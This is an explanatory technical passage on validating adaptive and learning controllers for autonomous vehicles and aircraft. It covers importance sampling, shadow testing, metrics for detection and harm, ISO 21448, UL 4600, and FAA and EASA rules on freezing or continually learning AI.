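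Testers who have found a failure can estimate how often it will happen by using importance sampling, which simulates rare conditions more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose one drive in 10,000 meets ice and half of those drives end in a crash. Ordinary simulation would produce one crash in 20,000 runs. If the tester puts ice in half of the runs, one run in four ends in a crash. Each crash then counts as 1/5,000 of a crash, because ice is 5,000 times as common in the simulation as on the road, and the estimate is again one in 20,000. But the tester has to supply the figure of one in 10,000. If ice is actually ten times as common, the estimated crash rate is ten times too low, no matter how many runs are simulated.

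Like adversarial training, both methods search only conditions the simulator can represent. The GRASP Lab programme therefore uses falsification in its offline design stage, which covers known unknowns.

Results from 2025 and 2026 are reasons for caution about using simulated failures to predict real ones. Tests in the trail-riding bicycle robot's simulator did not reveal which policy would fall immediately on the real bicycle. Banerjee and Gupta's anomaly detector and the best model in Ganai and colleagues' simulated boat test both did much worse on real data, though this may be because the real events were harder.

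Eschmann and colleagues' bobbing drones are a more direct example. The simulator reproduced the bobbing only after someone had seen it in flight and suspected that the velocity readings were arriving late.

An operator can measure how much its simulator leaves out by rebuilding real incidents in it. If 40 of 50 rebuilt incidents end in the same failure as the original, the other ten show what the simulator is missing. The 80% match rate is probably optimistic for future incidents, because engineers know what to include when they rebuild a past one.

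### Running the new version silently

Before a new version of a controller takes over, engineers can run it on a real vehicle beside the old one. The new version receives the same measurements, and a recorder stores the commands it would have sent. Engineers then study the moments when the two versions' commands differ. The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) reports that EASA's latest draft guidance allows for such "shadow operations" as a way to gather experience in service.

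Running the new version alongside the old one, with only the old one in control, exposes the new version to real surprises at almost no risk, but it doesn't show the effects of the new version's commands. Suppose the new version would have braked 60 m from an obstacle, but the old version waited until 40 m. Every speed recorded after the 60 m mark then reflects the old version's later braking. Engineers can simulate what would have happened if the new version had been in control, but then the simulator's errors affect the test again.

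Adaptive controllers are harder to test silently, with their commands kept from the plant. A program that only estimates λ can still learn in such a test, because it compares the command the brakes received with the deceleration that followed. But a model reference controller's commands cannot correct the tracking error during the test, so the error can persist and the gains keep changing. Its behaviour in the test may then be a poor guide to how it would behave in control.

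### Measuring detection, recovery and harm separately

A single success rate can favour the more dangerous controller. Take two invented controllers, each tested in 100 runs with an unfamiliar fault:

| Result in 100 runs | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected the fault in time to act | 95 | 70 |
| Recovered and finished the task | 80 | 50 |
| Stopped safely without finishing | 5 | 48 |
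| Caused harm | 15 | 2 |

Controller A detects more faults and finishes more tasks, but it causes harm more than seven times as often as Controller B. Controller B may have a better fallback, or it may drive so cautiously that even an undetected fault rarely hurts anyone. Which is better depends on the plant, because a delivery robot can stop whenever its uncertainty is high, while an aircraft cannot.

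Engineers can also use separate counts to see what to repair. A better detector, for example, would not have helped Waymo's car in the San Antonio flood. Testers should also record false alarms in normal runs, count a detection only if it leaves time to respond, and avoid the scoring practices that have inflated results in anomaly detection. Even if none of 100 runs is harmful, the upper bound on the rate of harm is still about 3% by the rule of three.

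### ISO 21448 and unknown hazardous scenarios

The main car standard on this problem is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, because the specification was incomplete or the sensors and software do not perform well enough. It does not cover faults, which the ISO 26262 series addresses, or cyberattacks.

The same loss of braking can therefore fall under different standards. ISO 21448 applies if λ drops to 0.25 because of ice, and ISO 26262 applies if it drops because a component has failed. The car measures the same weak deceleration in both cases, so its engineers need a response that works before anyone knows the cause.

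ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. A draft from ISO (2021) calls the unknown hazardous ones "Area 3". Nobody can test these one by one, so clause 11 of the final text, as listed in the contents published by ISO (2022), calls for an evaluation of the residual risk they pose, backed by validation results. Clause 13 covers observation after release and a process for resolving any problems found. The rule of three and Good-Turing estimation can help developers estimate the residual risk without listing the scenarios.

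The 2022 edition is still the published one. A second edition reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, according to ISO's project page for *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026). The listed scope includes remote assistance where it can lead to safety hazards, so it would cover a wrong answer about a school bus.

### UL 4600 and the safety case

UL 4600 is a US standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Its third edition, dated March 2023, added self-driving trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). This is the latest edition listed in the document history for UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023).

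The standard requires a safety case rather than a fixed set of tests. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. For the braking car, the top claim might be that the car stops before any obstacle within its operational design domain. One branch of the argument would be the proof for the car's safety filter. That proof assumes that full braking decelerates the car at 6 m/s², so the developers would need evidence for the assumption, such as brake measurements from the roads where the car will drive. A reviewer could then ask what happens on a road where nobody has measured the braking.

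UL 4600 lists points for developers to consider, but it describes these lists as "non-exhaustive", and design teams are expected to add their own. It also describes its requirements as necessary but "possibly not sufficient". This is a sensible way for a standard to treat unknown unknowns, but a developer can address every listed point and still miss an important one. The quality of a safety case depends heavily on whether its reviewers are independent and willing to look for gaps.

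Experts disagree on which levels of driving automation the older standards can cover. The listed scope of ISO 21448 extends to the highest level. However, *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) considers ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 insufficient from level 3 upwards, and recommends supplementing them with UL 4600 and the newer ISO 5083.

### Aviation rules on learning in operation

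The US FAA is the more explicit of the two large aviation authorities about controllers that keep learning. Version I of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from 2024, allows developers of "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, to record data in service and train a better version, but each new version has to go through safety assurance again. For "learning" AI, the agency considers it impossible to qualify each version, so developers would have to assure the learning process or build safeguards into the AI's operating environment. It treats such systems as a research topic and says they may need new regulations, for example on active monitoring or repeated certification. It also wants the industry to gain experience with AI on experimental aircraft and small drones first.

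EASA, the European aviation safety agency, is writing formal rules, but much of the relevant material is still in draft. Issue 02 of its guidance, *EASA Concept Paper* (Soudain, March 2024), covers supervised and some unsupervised learning and postpones reinforcement learning. EASA would at first accept no machine-learning components at the two highest assurance levels, which apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. Its aim is models that are robust "in all foreseeable conditions", which by definition excludes unknown unknowns.

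EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 for comment in June. It adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, including operations with no person present. The formal rule proposal from November 2025 is narrower. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* describes it as covering supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency had not yet responded to comments on the November proposal, and that a second proposal would apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

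These requirements fit a fixed model more easily than one that keeps learning. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) includes configuration control in AI assurance. Configuration control means tracking which version is in service, and a controller that changes itself in flight has no single version to track. The agency also wants authorities to ask how an operator will detect drifting data, falling performance and unexpected behaviour after deployment. Those questions apply to both fixed and learning systems.

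### Should a controller be frozen before approval?

The best argument for freezing a controller is that the test evidence then applies to the controller people will use. Investigators can also reproduce its decisions after an accident, and it cannot learn something false from a faulty sensor. The FAA warns that a system that learns anomalous or inaccurate information will need new kinds of mitigation.

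The plant can still change, however, after the software is frozen. Suppose the authorities approve the policy that brakes fully from 40 m away, and wear later reduces λ from 1 to 0.8. The car now needs almost 42 m to stop and hits the obstacle at 4 m/s. The software is the same, but the approval tests no longer reflect how the car behaves. Under the FAA's approach, developers of fixed AI must consider the conditions over the product's whole life, and the agency handles later departures from those conditions through its normal in-service safety programme.

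Freezing also delays repairs. If a situation that the old version handles badly arises three times a day across the fleet, and assuring a new version takes 30 days, the fleet will meet that situation 90 more times before the update arrives. The FAA acknowledges that the need for assurance limits how often developers can update, and wants assurance methods that require effort in proportion to the change. Meanwhile, operators can reduce exposure by restricting where and when the vehicles operate, as Waymo did after its flood and freeway incidents.

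A compromise is to fix the learning rule and the range of the adapted parameters but let the parameters vary within that range, as NASA did with the adaptive gain on its Space Launch System. For the braking car, engineers could restrict λ̂, the controller's estimate of λ, to values between 0.2 and 1 and test the car across the whole range, including cases where the estimate is wrong. The approval would then cover every version that learning can produce. This is practical for one or two parameters but not for thousands of network weights, because the number of combinations grows too fast to test. As with any form of projection, the true value may lie outside the approved range.
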